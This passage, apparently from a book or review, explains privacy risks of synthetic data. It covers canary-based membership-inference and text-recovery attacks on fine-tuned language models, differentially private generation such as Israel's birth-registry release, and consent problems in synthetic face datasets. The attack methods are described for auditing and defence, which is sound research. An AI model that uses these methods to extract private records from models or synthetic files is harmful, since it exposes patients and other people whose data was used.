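People who test language models for leaks usually plant very strange canaries, because a model has to store the details of a text it could not have predicted. They usually measure strangeness by *perplexity*. A perplexity of 250 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 250 equally likely ones. Random strings of tokens reached a perplexity of about 100,000 in these experiments.

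For an attacker with access to the model, the attack worked better on stranger canaries. For an attacker with only the synthetic text, strangeness helped up to a point and then made the attack worse, until it did no better than guessing. The model had memorised the strangest canaries, but the text it generated contained no trace of them. When prompted for a news article about sport, the model begins as sports articles usually do, and is then very unlikely to produce a random string.

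Meeus and colleagues built canaries that begin with words from a real text and end with something improbable. The model may well generate a similar opening, which makes it more likely to continue with part of the memorised ending. They kept the overall perplexity and the number of copies constant, so that only the opening changed. For film reviews, the AUC was 0.67 without a familiar opening and 0.76 with a 30-word one. Real excerpts, which are familiar throughout, gave 0.74. For news, the best result was 0.72, with a 20-word opening, but a ten-word opening did worse than none.

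The advantage is modest, and it disappeared when the attacker was allowed false alarms on only 1% of the canaries left out of training. But doctors' letters have a similar structure to these canaries. In thousands of them, the doctor thanks a colleague for referring a 52-year-old woman before describing what is unusual about her. A hospital that tests its generator with random strings could conclude that it leaks nothing, even though the hospital's own letters have the form most likely to leave a trace in the generated text.

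### Releasing the text or releasing the model

The hospital could also have given the company the tuned model and let it generate its own letters. This is never safer than sharing only the synthetic letters, because anyone with the model can generate synthetic text and also query the model in other ways. Meeus and colleagues estimated the difference by varying the number of copies of a review canary in the training data. An attacker who had only the synthetic text did about as well with 16 copies as an attacker who had the model did with two, a ratio of eight. When false alarms had to be rare, the attacker with the model needed only one copy to match 16, which doubled the ratio.

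Counting word pairs is a crude way to read a large file, however. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, replaced the counts with a second language model. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3, in a version with 12 billion parameters, on emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, with ten copies each of 3,000 canaries. They generated 100,000 synthetic emails and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Gemma on those. A canary *c* then gets the score

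*s*(*c*) = log P(*c* | model trained on the synthetic emails) − log P(*c* | original model).

The score is higher if the synthetic emails have made the canary more probable. Small traces scattered over thousands of emails add up in the second model, even when no single email resembles the canary. This attack is much stronger than the earlier one, and more realistic because the attacker doesn't need the private emails or several other generators.

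The second model could also recover text. Given the first 50 tokens of a canary, it completed the next ten exactly or nearly exactly more often for canaries in the original training data than for those left out. An outsider who knew how a patient's letter began might therefore learn what came next using only the synthetic letters.

The stronger attack also qualifies the finding about strange canaries. Mitchell and colleagues planted some canaries that looked almost like gibberish but were written by Gemma, with its word choice set to be extremely random. These were the easiest to detect from the synthetic emails, while strings of truly random tokens were the hardest. Strange text can therefore leave a trace if a language model could conceivably have written it, though a word-pair count may be too weak to find it.

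Even so, Mitchell and colleagues found that canaries were much harder to detect from the synthetic emails than from the model, so it is worth keeping the model private. Because they released 100,000 emails in every test, they could not tell how much more a larger release would reveal.

### What a second model gives away

The attack by Mitchell and colleagues matters beyond testing because it involves training a fresh model on synthetic text, which the drug company also intends to do. The company's model would pick up the same traces, and the company may not know they are there. Anyone who bought the model could look for them without having seen the synthetic letters.

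In *Generated Data with Fake Privacy*, Akkus, Aghdam and colleagues (2024) found that language models leaked more personal information after being fine-tuned on generated text. They tested Pythia, a family of open models whose pre-training data included Enron emails and American court opinions.

In the first experiment, Akkus and colleagues gave the largest Pythia model the openings of 2,220 Enron emails and had it write continuations. They fine-tuned three smaller Pythia models on the resulting text. They then showed each model five names with the matching email addresses, followed by a sixth name, and counted an answer as a leak if it was close enough to the real address. Over 1,000 test rows, the number of leaks rose from 36 to 52 for the smallest model, from 41 to 53 for the middle one and from 48 to 58 for the largest of the three. These are the attacker's best results across several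 layouts and training settings.

The second experiment used *self-instruct*, a method in which a model writes practice tasks and their answers. Akkus and colleagues wrote 64 legal tasks and 75 worked examples drawn from court opinions. Llama 3, a model from Meta, produced thousands more in the same style, and the researchers fine-tuned a Pythia model on those. They tried to distinguish 100 court opinions in Pythia's pre-training data from 100 that were not in it. Before fine-tuning, four attacks had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than guessing. Afterwards, the best AUCs were between 0.73 and 0.87.

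In the email experiment, the generator had been trained on the same emails as the models later trained on its output, so its continuations could have included real addresses. In the legal experiment, the generator came from a different model family and produced exercises that probably did not contain the 100 opinions. Akkus and colleagues suggest that training on similar material strengthened Pythia's existing memorization of the opinions.

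This leak differs from the one in the hospital example, where private information would travel from the source through the synthetic letters into a new model. Akkus and colleagues mostly measured whether generated data can make a model reveal more of the information it had already learned. *Position* cites their experiments as showing that synthetic data can pass on its dependence on the training data, but Mitchell and colleagues provide better evidence for that.

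The size of the effect is also open to doubt. The generated emails contained more than 60,000 pairs of names and addresses, many of which followed a simple pattern, such as "dhansen" for Don Hansen. A model that has learned the pattern can produce correct addresses it never memorised. Akkus and colleagues repeated the test on OPT, a Meta model trained without any emails, and it too matched more addresses after fine-tuning with some of the layouts. They take this as confirmation, but OPT had no Enron addresses to recall from its original training, so the result points at least as much to use of the pattern, or to details supplied by the generated emails.

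The legal experiment presented the court opinions to the fine-tuned model in the format of its training tasks but to the original model as plain text, so fine-tuning was not the only difference between the two tests. The highest AUCs also come from the most successful of 96 combinations of settings, though Akkus and colleagues report a clear increase for all of them. A developer can reduce the risk by training more gently. Making the generator's choices more random, which made its data less repetitive, lowered the average AUC only from 0.71 to 0.69.

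### Synthetic clinical notes

Experiments on medical text show both copied and uncopied traces of the training records. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025) planted five canaries containing names, addresses and dates of birth in a collection of clinical notes, with 100 copies of each. Without differential privacy, three of the five appeared in the synthetic notes. An ordinary search would detect copying on this scale, but the copying took far more repetition than the 12 or 16 copies in the film reviews, and five canaries are too few to support a general rate.

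*Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) tested a model that answers questions about patients and found only a small difference between records it was trained on and other records. The paper reports work in progress.

Hospitals often remove names and addresses from their notes before reusing them. The review *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* warns that a generator trained on such records can still reproduce them, and that a rare combination of medicines may be enough to identify someone. In *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) compared removing names and addresses with several other protections. They used 5,000 records from Synthea, a program that invents patients, so no real person was at risk. They added 100 canaries, which were records of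 patients with a made-up medicine such as "Mabsartinib", and included between one and 64 copies of each.

The researchers prepared the records in different ways and fine-tuned two language models on each version. To test whether a model had learned a secret, they measured the probability it assigned to the invented medicine, both as the next words of the record and as the answer to a question about the patient.

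- Training on the original records gave the most capable models and leaked heavily.
- Removing names, addresses and other identifiers hardly helped, because the name of a medicine is not an identifier and stayed in the text.
- Having another language model paraphrase each record gave better protection. The instruction was to preserve every medical fact, however, and in their example the invented medicine survived.
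- Telling the paraphrasing model to replace any rare detail that could single out a patient worked much better. With GPT-5.5 doing the rewriting, the secrets stayed well protected even at 64 copies, and the models trained on the result lost little capability.

The last result is encouraging for a hospital that wants to prevent leaks into downstream models. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that it comes with no mathematical guarantee. An invented medicine is also easier to notice than an unusual combination of ordinary facts. A model that follows the instruction should replace "porphyria" with a more common disease, which protects the woman but makes the file useless to anyone studying porphyria.

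The rewriting model also has to read the real records. Larger models generally protected the secrets better, but using one that runs on another company's computers means sending patients' letters outside the hospital. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) avoided this by using only open models in a secure environment to rephrase notes from MIMIC, a large American collection of de-identified hospital records. The synthetic notes were mostly faithful to the originals, though they left out some facts and introduced others. Each rephrased note still describes a real patient's treatment, much as each row of a partially synthetic file still belongs to a real respondent, so the patient's privacy still depends on how well MIMIC was de-identified.

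### General models that only receive a prompt

Instead of fine-tuning, the hospital could ask a general model to write a letter about a patient with a blood disorder. The model could not leak the hospital's letters because it would never receive them. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide to generating private synthetic data, puts this approach in a separate category from methods that use real data.

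Whether prompting a model uses real data depends on what is in the prompt. Pasting in a real letter and asking for more like it uses real data even without any training, so Ponomareva and colleagues group it with fine-tuning.

*Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* describes a borderline case. To train a system that finds symptoms in Spanish-language records, the researchers asked a Llama model to write sentences in the style of a clinician. Each prompt included a short phrase that annotators had marked in real records. The phrases had appeared in an earlier publication, and the researchers had checked by hand that none identified anyone. They conclude that the sentences carried no risk of containing patient information. That is reasonable as far as confidentiality goes, but because the phrases came from patients' notes, somebody should still record their source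 and whether the patients' terms allowed this use.

Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) argue in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* that researchers can share and reuse synthetic text without the burdens of consent and de-identification if it is not based on a real patient. This is true of text about purely invented patients, but their survey also covers text that a model generates from real patients' records, notes and care plans.

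*Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) first generates facts about a fictional client, then uses a language model only to turn them into prose, so anyone can compare a note with the facts it was supposed to contain. It also cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers used examples written by ChatGPT to train a small local model to find medical terms. The small model scored 64.0 out of 100, against 23.4 for ChatGPT attempting the task directly, and no real patient's text left the institution.

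Invented notes may not resemble real ones closely enough. *Measuring the gap*, a study of software that removes identifying details from medical text, calls synthetic notes a privacy-compliant alternative to patient records, but reports that other researchers have found that they lack the habits of particular hospitals and specialties. Most of the studies that Apartsin and Aperstein surveyed tested their systems only on more synthetic text, which would not reveal the problem. This gap in quality creates the pressure to use real letters, because a generator trained on letters by a hospital's own doctors will write more like them.

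Even if the hospital's patients are protected, the people whose emails or court cases were used to pre-train a general model may not be. Maurya's *When Privacy Guarantees Meet Pre-Trained LLMs* describes synthetic financial documents that were generated with differential privacy from public company filings but still appeared to leak private details. The privacy guarantee covered only the fine-tuning. Because the model's developer had not disclosed the pre-training data, it was unclear whether the details came from that data or from the filings.

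## Israel's birth registry and synthesis with a mathematical guarantee

Differential privacy can cover a whole generator if the generator was trained only on the records that need protecting. Israel's Ministry of Health relied on this in February 2024, when it released a synthetic version of the national registry's live births for 2014. Hod and Canetti (2024), two computer scientists who designed the release with the ministry, described their method in *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births*, which a leading security conference published in 2025.

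Officials at the ministry and at TIMNA, its platform for research on health data, helped set the requirements and insisted on microdata. A synthetic file is harder to protect than a few tables because it has to support analyses that nobody has thought of yet. The release also had to have *faithfulness*, meaning that its records should stay close to the real ones and not just reproduce their averages, and *face privacy*, meaning that it should look private to people who have never heard of differential privacy. These aims conflict, since a row that closely resembles a real birth looks like a leak. Hod and Canetti removed rare or implausible records, less than 1.5% of the total. A reader could easily mistake a rare row for somebody they know, even if the generator had invented it.

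### What the definition promises

In the hospital example, an attacker's result had to look much the same whether or not the woman's record *x* was in the source data *S*. Differential privacy puts a number on "much the same". A generator *G* satisfies it at strength ε (epsilon) if, for every dataset *S*, every record *x* and every set *R* of files that *G* might produce,

P(*G*(*S* with *x*) ∈ *R*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*G*(*S* without *x*) ∈ *R*),

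and the same holds with "with" and "without" exchanged. At an epsilon of 0, nobody's record has any effect, so the file has nothing to do with the data.

The usual way to meet the condition is to add random noise. Suppose the hospital wants to publish the number of its patients with porphyria, which is four with the woman and three without her. It adds a random whole number whose probability shrinks by a factor of *e*^ε with each step away from zero. Her record changes the true count by one, so it changes the probability of any published figure by at most that factor. The noise averages about 1/ε in size, or one patient at an epsilon of 1 and ten patients at 0.1. If the hospital also publishes a noisy count for patients from outside the village, the subtraction that exposed her is no longer exact. But the epsilons add up for anyone who appears in both counts, so two counts with an epsilon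 of 1 each give a total of 2.

Bayes' rule turns epsilon into odds. An attacker who sees the file multiplies the earlier odds that the woman was in the data by the ratio of the two probabilities, so

odds after seeing the file ≤ *e*^ε × odds before.

An attacker who starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1. At an epsilon of 1 these can rise to at most 2.72 to 1, or about 73%.

| Epsilon | A belief of 50% can rise to | A belief of 1% can rise to |
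|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

A national birth registry is supposed to include every birth, so learning that a mother is in it reveals little. She would be more concerned about someone inferring a fact such as her baby's weight. The same arithmetic applies to that inference if the definition compares two datasets that differ only in the values of her record. Changing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a generator that satisfies the definition above at an epsilon of 1 satisfies this stricter version only at 2. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore warn against comparing epsilons without checking which version each one uses.

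Many methods meet only a weaker condition, which adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side of the inequality. Delta allows for rare failures of the epsilon limit. It has to be tiny, because a hospital that picked one of its 1,000 patients at random and published her entire record would satisfy the weaker condition with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of 1/1,000. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend a delta below 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of people in the data. One example is 1/*n*^1.1, which is about two in a million for a file the size of Israel's. Zhao and colleagues, whose position paper criticised distance checks, add that the failures may fall mostly on rare and minority records. Hod and Canetti avoided these failures by proving their guarantee without a delta.

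### Choosing a generator without using up the guarantee

Every use of the registry adds to epsilon, even just to choose a method, so Hod and Canetti first compared generators on public American birth records. They chose PrivBayes, one of the two differentially private generators in the earlier attacks on Texan hospital records. PrivBayes works out, with some deliberate randomness, which columns depend on which others. It then counts how often combinations of values occur, adds noise to the counts, and draws new rows from the noisy counts.

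American births could not show which settings would suit Israeli ones. For that, Hod and Canetti used a technique called *private selection* on the real registry:

1. The program picks a configuration at random and generates a candidate file.
2. It scores the candidate on eight accuracy tests, each with a threshold. The scores depend on the real records, so they need noise too.
3. If the candidate misses a threshold, the program discards it and starts again. Otherwise it releases the file.

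Generating a candidate uses an epsilon of 4 and scoring it uses 0.99, for a total of 4.99 per attempt. Because nobody sees the failures, even a hundred attempts only double this total. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that a single attempt produces the file *y* and passes, and *p* the probability that it passes with any file. Repeating until something passes releases *y* with probability *p*(*y*)/*p*. One mother's record can change the top and the bottom of this fraction by a factor of at most *e*^4.99 each, so it can change the result by a factor of at most *e*^9.98, which gives the release an epsilon of 9.98.

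The ministry published 165,915 records with six fields, such as the mother's age and the baby's weight, with a document explaining the file and the code that made it. The US Census Bureau had withheld such details for the SIPP file. Differential privacy assumes that an attacker knows the method, so only the random draws have to stay secret. This removes most of the conflict between documenting where a file came from and keeping its source confidential.

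A published method can still contain errors. Hod and Canetti report an error in a *sensitivity* that was found after the release. Sensitivity is the most that one record can change a computed number, and it determines how much noise the number needs. The leak of column ranges in the Texan experiment also came from a fault in the software, although the theory was sound. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a more common fault in the training of private AI models. The usual proofs assume that the program picks each record for a training step independently at random, but most programs shuffle the records and work through them in order. The true epsilon can then be up to four times the reported one.

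An attack can expose such faults. If an attack correctly flags a share *t* of the people in the data and wrongly flags a share *f* of those outside it, epsilon must be at least ln(*t*/*f*) when delta is zero. For example, if an attack flags 30% of members and 1% of non-members, epsilon is at least 3.4, so a claim of 1 would be wrong. A failed attack does not prove that the claimed epsilon is correct.

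### How much protection an epsilon of 9.98 gives

Taken literally, *e*^9.98 means that a mother's record could make the published file about 21,600 times as probable. Hod and Canetti acknowledge that a limit of this size means little in the worst case. Ponomareva and colleagues class the protection as strong up to an epsilon of 1, reasonable up to 10, and weak or absent above that. The registry's 9.98 is just inside the reasonable range, but they also call an epsilon of 10 "formally almost vacuous". They consider such values reasonable because the protection may still be substantial in practice.

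The formal limit differs from practice partly because epsilon records only the worst ratio, which may arise for outputs that almost never occur. If a hospital adds noise from a bell curve (*Gaussian* noise) with a standard deviation half the largest change one person can make, it satisfies differential privacy with an epsilon of 10 and a delta of 0.00001. The best possible attacker, starting at 50%, would then guess correctly only 84% of the time, although the epsilon alone would allow near certainty.

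Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, replaced the single epsilon with the whole trade-off between an attack's correct hits and its false alarms. They derived limits of the same form on the risks of identifying someone, inferring a fact about them and reconstructing their record. SYNTHIA, a European project on synthetic health data, interviewed two of the researchers in *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data* (2026). The interview gives an example with Gaussian noise in which the usual conversion put the maximum risk at 99% and the new one at 26%. The researchers add that epsilons as high as 100 often limit practical attacks well.

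These figures don't apply directly to the birth registry, because PrivBayes uses a different kind of noise. The registry's epsilon of 9.98 may overstate the danger for a similar reason, since it adds up worst cases that may never occur together. Even so, the ministry can offer mothers only a weak mathematical guarantee, plus whatever reassurance comes from failed attacks on the file. With an epsilon of 1, the guarantee would be strong enough without those tests.

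### What a later user inherits

The guarantee covers anything computed from the released file, a property called *post-processing*. Suppose a company trains a model on the file, and *R* is the set of files that would produce a model with a given trait, such as repeating a particular mother's details. The inequality limits how much her record can change the probability of any set, including *R*, so the model has the same epsilon as the file. The same is true of a second model trained on the first model's output.

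A second language model picked up traces of Enron emails from synthetic text, which shows why this matters. Differential privacy limits in advance how much such traces can reveal, though a downstream model can still absorb them. It is the only protection for source data that passes on automatically, without the company having to sign or even know about anything.

The original guarantee holds only as long as nobody returns to the real records. A validation service like the Census Bureau's releases new statistics from those records, which adds to epsilon if the answers carry noise and ends the guarantee if they don't. Choosing the most realistic items from a synthetic collection also counts as returning to the real records if it involves comparing the items with them. For a total epsilon of 10, Ponomareva and colleagues suggest allotting 9 to training the generator and 1 to such a selection.

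### Private synthetic text

Letters can't be counted as easily as six columns of births, so developers have instead adapted three ordinary ways of generating text with a language model. Ponomareva and colleagues compare them in a guide first published in December 2025.

*Private fine-tuning* changes how the model learns. The program limits how far each letter can push the model's parameters to a fixed maximum *C*, adds up the pushes from a random batch of *B* letters, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to *C*, and only then adjusts the parameters:

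adjustment ∝ (sum of the limited pushes + noise) / *B*.

No letter can contribute more than *C*, and the noise hides a contribution of that size. Because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing, the finished model can write any number of letters without further loss of privacy. Ponomareva and colleagues find that this method gives the best text, but it requires access to the model's parameters and a lot of computing. They prefer it for collections of more than 10,000 records and advise against it below 5,000, so it is unsuitable for the hospital with 1,000 patients.

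*Private prediction* leaves the model unchanged and adds the noise while the model writes. The program distributes the real letters among many copies of a prompt, each asking for a similar letter. The model predicts the next token for each copy, and the program combines these predictions with noise to pick one token, then adds it to every copy. One patient's letter appears in only one copy, so it has little influence on the combined choice. But every token adds to epsilon. With about 1,000 real letters and an epsilon of 10, the hospital would get about 25 synthetic letters of 200 tokens each.

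Some versions use less epsilon by first getting a prediction from a public model. If that prediction is close to the one from the copies with access to the letters, the program uses the public prediction and no epsilon is used on the private one. Common phrases such as "thank you for referring" then use almost no epsilon, so the program can save it for the words that depend on the patients.

The third route, *private evolution*, uses the real letters only to choose among texts that a public model has written:

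1. The public model writes a large pool of letters without seeing any real ones.
2. Each real letter votes for the synthetic letter it most resembles.
3. The program adds noise to the vote totals and keeps the letters with the most votes.
4. The model rewrites the winners in several ways, and the voting starts again.

This method is the only one of the three that can work with fewer than 1,000 records, and it suits an epsilon below 1. It also keeps the letters out of the language model, since the program needs only numerical summaries of them to measure resemblance. But it cannot teach the model anything, so if the public model has never learned how haematologists write, the votes can only pick the closest of its poor imitations. Somebody also has to write the opening prompts using public knowledge of what the private letters are like.

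### Why rare groups lose the most

The noise is the same size for large and small groups. An error of ten patients hardly matters in a count of 40,000, but it makes a count of four useless. All three ways of generating text have this problem. The woman's letter about porphyria has only one vote, which the noise can easily hide. In private fine-tuning, an unusual letter tends to change the model a lot because the model predicted it badly, so the limit on how much each letter can change the model most reduces the effect of the letters it could learn most from. Synthetic texts made this way also tend to be shorter than real ones, and Ponomareva and colleagues think this is probably because differential privacy affects unusual data more.

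Better engineering can reduce the loss but cannot remove it. If the file reliably showed that a single patient had porphyria, its contents would depend on her record more than a small epsilon allows. A few dozen patients with the disease could appear in a useful form at an epsilon of 1, since each adds only a small part of the total.

Ponomareva and colleagues cite interviews with professional data users who feared that the noise would lead them to wrong conclusions. These users wanted tests against real uses and clear standards for when to rely on such data. The ministry's eight tests address that concern for the statistics they cover, but are less help to someone studying the most unusual births, whose records may be among those that Hod and Canetti removed. Similar worries motivated the ban on noise at the US Census Bureau.

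### What the guarantee leaves out

The definition does not cover whether a person agreed to the use, so even an epsilon of 0.1 would not bring a marketing file within the patients' consent. Ponomareva and colleagues write that, with suitable settings and audits, private synthetic data can be "treated as fully anonymous" and used relatively freely to train models. This is sound advice on confidentiality, but if the source data came with limits on how it could be used, following the advice could hide those limits from later users. Their guide also recommends tracking the lineage of synthetic data, and a lineage record could include the patients' terms as well as the epsilon.

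The guarantee also doesn't cover facts about groups, such as a link between a mother's age and premature birth, because no single record affects them much.

Protection also weakens when the same fact appears in several records. If the guarantee applies to each letter separately at an epsilon of 1, and twelve letters repeat the woman's diagnosis, her protection is only equivalent to an epsilon of 12. The hospital can fix this by treating all her letters as one unit, but that requires more noise or fewer letters. The problem is much harder to fix when the fact also appears in other people's records, such as when several family members discuss one relative's illness, because the hospital would have to know which of their letters mention her. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore recommend also removing names and other identifiers, though they say this is not sufficient without differential privacy.

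Finally, as with the synthetic financial documents, the guarantee does not cover a public model's pre-training data. All three routes to private text have this gap, since even private fine-tuning usually starts from a public model. Ponomareva and colleagues list generating good private text without such a model as an unsolved problem. PrivBayes avoids the gap because it does not use a pre-trained model.

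### When researchers claim privacy

In their conference audit, Zhao and colleagues checked how often AI researchers who mention privacy support it with evidence of this kind. They used a set of rules to search papers accepted by ICML, NeurIPS and ACL in 2024 and 2025 for synthetic data, language about privacy, and a formal guarantee or an attack to support it. Across the conferences, a substantial share of the papers that used synthetic data mentioned privacy without any such support.

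The rules could detect privacy language but not identify what a paper claimed with it. Nearly every NeurIPS paper mentioned privacy, largely because the conference requires an ethics statement, so a mention there often isn't a claim. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and present the audit as a description of how researchers write about privacy, not as an estimate of how many datasets leak. They also found that the conferences' instructions to authors do not explain how to support a privacy claim based on synthetic data. Of seven commercial tools they reviewed, they list only one, from DataCebo, as offering a quantifiable guarantee with a stated epsilon.

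Their remedy, the *Minimum Privacy Claim Standard*, starts by asking authors why they used synthetic data. Authors who used it only as a practical way to reduce exposure need no further justification. Those who present it as evidence of privacy must meet three conditions:

- **Threat model:** they state what kind of attacker they have in mind and what that attacker is trying to learn.
- **Scope:** they state which risks the claim covers and which it doesn't.
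- **Evidence:** they provide at least one kind of support, such as a stated epsilon, the result of an attack, or risks reported separately for different groups.

The birth registry could meet all three conditions by citing its epsilon of 9.98, but so could a file with an epsilon of 50. The standard lets readers challenge a claim, but they still have to judge whether the protection is good enough.

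Some practitioners say that synthetic data is a pragmatic way to reduce exposure and that formal audits are often impractical. Zhao and colleagues accept this use and object only when authors then cite the use of synthetic data as proof of privacy. Others argue that the data is reasonably safe if nobody has found copying or reidentified anyone. Zhao and colleagues agree that such results are informative, but think people have come to treat them as conclusive. The successful attacks on files that had passed distance checks support their position.

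The third objection is that authors need only disclose what their data does and does not protect against. Zhao and colleagues partly agree, and most of their standard is disclosure. They also require evidence, because disclosure alone doesn't show how far a risk has fallen. For example, a hospital can truthfully state that its letters are synthetic and contain no names without showing whether the woman with porphyria is safe.

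## Synthetic faces and the consent of the people photographed

The hospital's patients had signed a form, but most of the people whose photographs trained face-recognition systems had not, because researchers copied the pictures from websites. The generators that produce synthetic faces were usually trained on the same pictures, even though synthetic faces are supposed to end this copying.

A face recogniser turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and treats two photographs as the same person if their embeddings are similar enough. To learn this, it needs pictures of many people, with many pictures of each person at different angles and in different light. A synthetic training set therefore has to contain dozens of pictures of each invented person, and they must all look like the same person.

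### Tracing DCFace back to its photographs

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *DCFace*, described one such set, which other researchers have since used and tested widely. Its smaller version has about 550,000 images of 10,000 invented people. Kim and colleagues made it as follows:

1. A diffusion model that had learned from FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr, generated 200,000 portraits of invented people.
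2. The researchers discarded portraits with sunglasses and any that looked too much like someone in CASIA-WebFace, a collection of celebrity photographs. They then removed portraits that resembled each other, which left 62,570.
3. For each invented person they kept, a program picked 50 real photographs from CASIA-WebFace to supply the "style", meaning the pose, lighting, expression and picture quality.
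4. A second model, the mixer, which had learned from CASIA-WebFace, drew the invented person in the style of each real photograph.

The last five images of each person are copies of the original portrait. Each of the other 50 was made with a particular celebrity photograph as a direct input, in addition to what the two models had learned from images of other people. The recogniser that checked for resemblance was trained on a third collection, WebFace4M, made up of celebrity pictures found through Google's image search.

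### What the people pictured agreed to

Yi, Lei and colleagues (2014) explain in *Learning Face Representation from Scratch* how they built CASIA-WebFace. A program listed celebrities on the film website IMDb who were born between 1940 and 2014, downloaded the photographs on their pages and sorted the faces by name. The dataset contains 494,414 images of 10,575 people. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 synthetic face datasets, says that nobody asked the people in CASIA-WebFace or WebFace4M for their consent. Yi and colleagues did cite users' privacy as a reason Facebook might never release its own rival collection.

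FFHQ seems better because NVIDIA, the chip company that made it, took only photographs whose uploaders had chosen licences that allow reuse and adaptation, at least for non-commercial purposes. But photographers grant these licences, and the people pictured may not know about them. *FFHQ Dataset* (Harvey, 2023), an audit of the collection, traced the faces to 14,522 Flickr accounts and found no explicit consent from photographers or subjects. According to age labels that other researchers added, about 12,600 of the faces belong to people under 18.

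NVIDIA also tells users not to use FFHQ to develop or improve facial recognition. Harvey dates this warning to March 2022, about a year before DCFace appeared. Kim and colleagues used a ready-made model trained on FFHQ, so they could work without downloading the photographs or opening the page with the warning. The restriction on use applied to the photographs but was not passed on with the model, so it was hidden in the sense used for the hospital's file.

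### Whether real faces reappear

In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) compared every image in six synthetic datasets with every photograph in a collection used to train its generator. They inspected the 1,500 most similar pairs for each dataset and counted a pair as a leak only if several observers agreed unanimously. They found real people in all six datasets, sometimes in a nearly identical picture and sometimes in a different pose or light. For DCFace, they easily found matches among the first 100 pairs, despite its filter.

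The filter may have failed because Kim and colleagues checked the portraits before the mixer combined them with real photographs. They had designed the mixer to ignore who was in the style photograph, but they suspected that its more detailed settings let through some information about that person's identity. A celebrity's features could therefore have returned after the check, although Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel did not test this. The filter also compared the portraits only with CASIA-WebFace, not with FFHQ, the collection used to train the portrait model.

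Comparing pairs of synthetic faces and training photos by eye shows that some leaks exist, but not how often they occur. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel excluded pictures of children, because both software and people are bad at telling children apart. They also excluded many pairs with high similarity scores that did not convince the observers.

A quicker method is to count how many synthetic images a recogniser would match to somebody in a real collection. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) showed that this count is nearly meaningless. In all nine synthetic datasets tested, at least 99.9% of the images matched someone in CASIA-WebFace, even though five of the generators had not been trained on it. Almost any face has a look-alike among half a million photographs. The count also depends heavily on the recogniser. One matched 0.3% of the HyperFace dataset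 to a celebrity collection, and another matched 97.4% to the same collection.

Their replacement, *Scaled Overlap*, compares synthetic people with real ones. Let *s* be the similarity between a random synthetic person and the closest real person, and *r* the similarity between a random real person and the closest other real person, both averaged over five recognisers. Then

Scaled Overlap = 100 × P(*s* > *r*).

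This is an AUC multiplied by 100. A score of 50 means that the invented people are no closer to real people than real people are to each other, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues treat anything higher as a leak. These are the scores against CASIA-WebFace:

| Synthetic dataset | Generator learned from CASIA-WebFace | Scaled Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| SFace2 | yes | 68.5 |
| IDNet | yes | 57.1 |
| CemiFace | yes | 44.4 |
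| DCFace | yes | 43.4 |
| SynFace | no | 20.8 |
| IDiff-Face | no | 15.6 |
| Syn-Multi-PIE | no | 15.2 |
| Digi2Real | no | 6.8 |
| HyperFace | no | 5.1 |

DCFace passes, but all four generators that learned from the celebrity photographs scored at least twice as high as any that did not. The nine generators differ in other ways too, so this comparison does not establish that the photographs caused the gap, but the gap resembles the one between participants and outsiders in the tests on tabular data. Training on the photographs seems to have made DCFace's synthetic faces more like the real celebrities, though not unusually close to them on average. An average below 50 is also compatible with the individual matches that Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel found, since a few exposed people barely change it.

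The worst result was CemiFace's score of 93.3 against WebFace4M. Borsukiewicz and colleagues looked at the images and found that five of the 55 files for each invented person were copies of a real photograph. CemiFace had followed DCFace's practice of repeating one portrait five times, but used real portraits. As a result, one file in eleven in a dataset published as synthetic was a photograph of a real person. Removing these files lowered the score only to 89, so the generated images leaked as well.

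### How a generator can get round consent

A synthetic face that resembles nobody can still depend on photographs that people never agreed to share. Whitney and Norman are concerned with what happens to law enforcement in that case. Their argument, in outline, is:

1. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on its power to police unfair and deceptive business practices.
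2. Deception is the more useful of the two for data collection. The FTC has to show that a company misled people about something that mattered to them, but not that it meant to.
3. A company caught this way can lose the models it built as well as the data, which frightens it more than a modest fine.
4. A developer that trains on synthetic faces can obscure where they came from. Enforcers can connect the faces to the original photographs only if somebody kept a record of the link.
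5. Without that link, the FTC has to argue unfairness. It then has to show a substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs.
6. Companies therefore have less to fear from collecting photographs without proper consent.

Whitney and Norman illustrate the fifth step with Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain whose face-recognition system falsely flagged customers from some groups as likely criminals. The FTC won a settlement by arguing unfairness, but the facts were extreme. The system had also been trained on shop camera footage without the customers' consent, so the FTC could in principle have acted earlier, over the lack of consent. If Rite Aid had bought a system trained on synthetic faces, the FTC would not have had that option.

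The argument works best against a company that breaks a promise to its own users and then uses a generator to hide the evidence. It fits DCFace less well. The makers of CASIA-WebFace promised the actors on IMDb nothing, so it would have been hard to show that anyone deceived them, even before the photographs were used to generate synthetic faces. For pictures like these, a law that requires consent whether or not anyone was deceived offers more protection. Illinois has such a law, which requires companies to get written consent before they collect biometric data.

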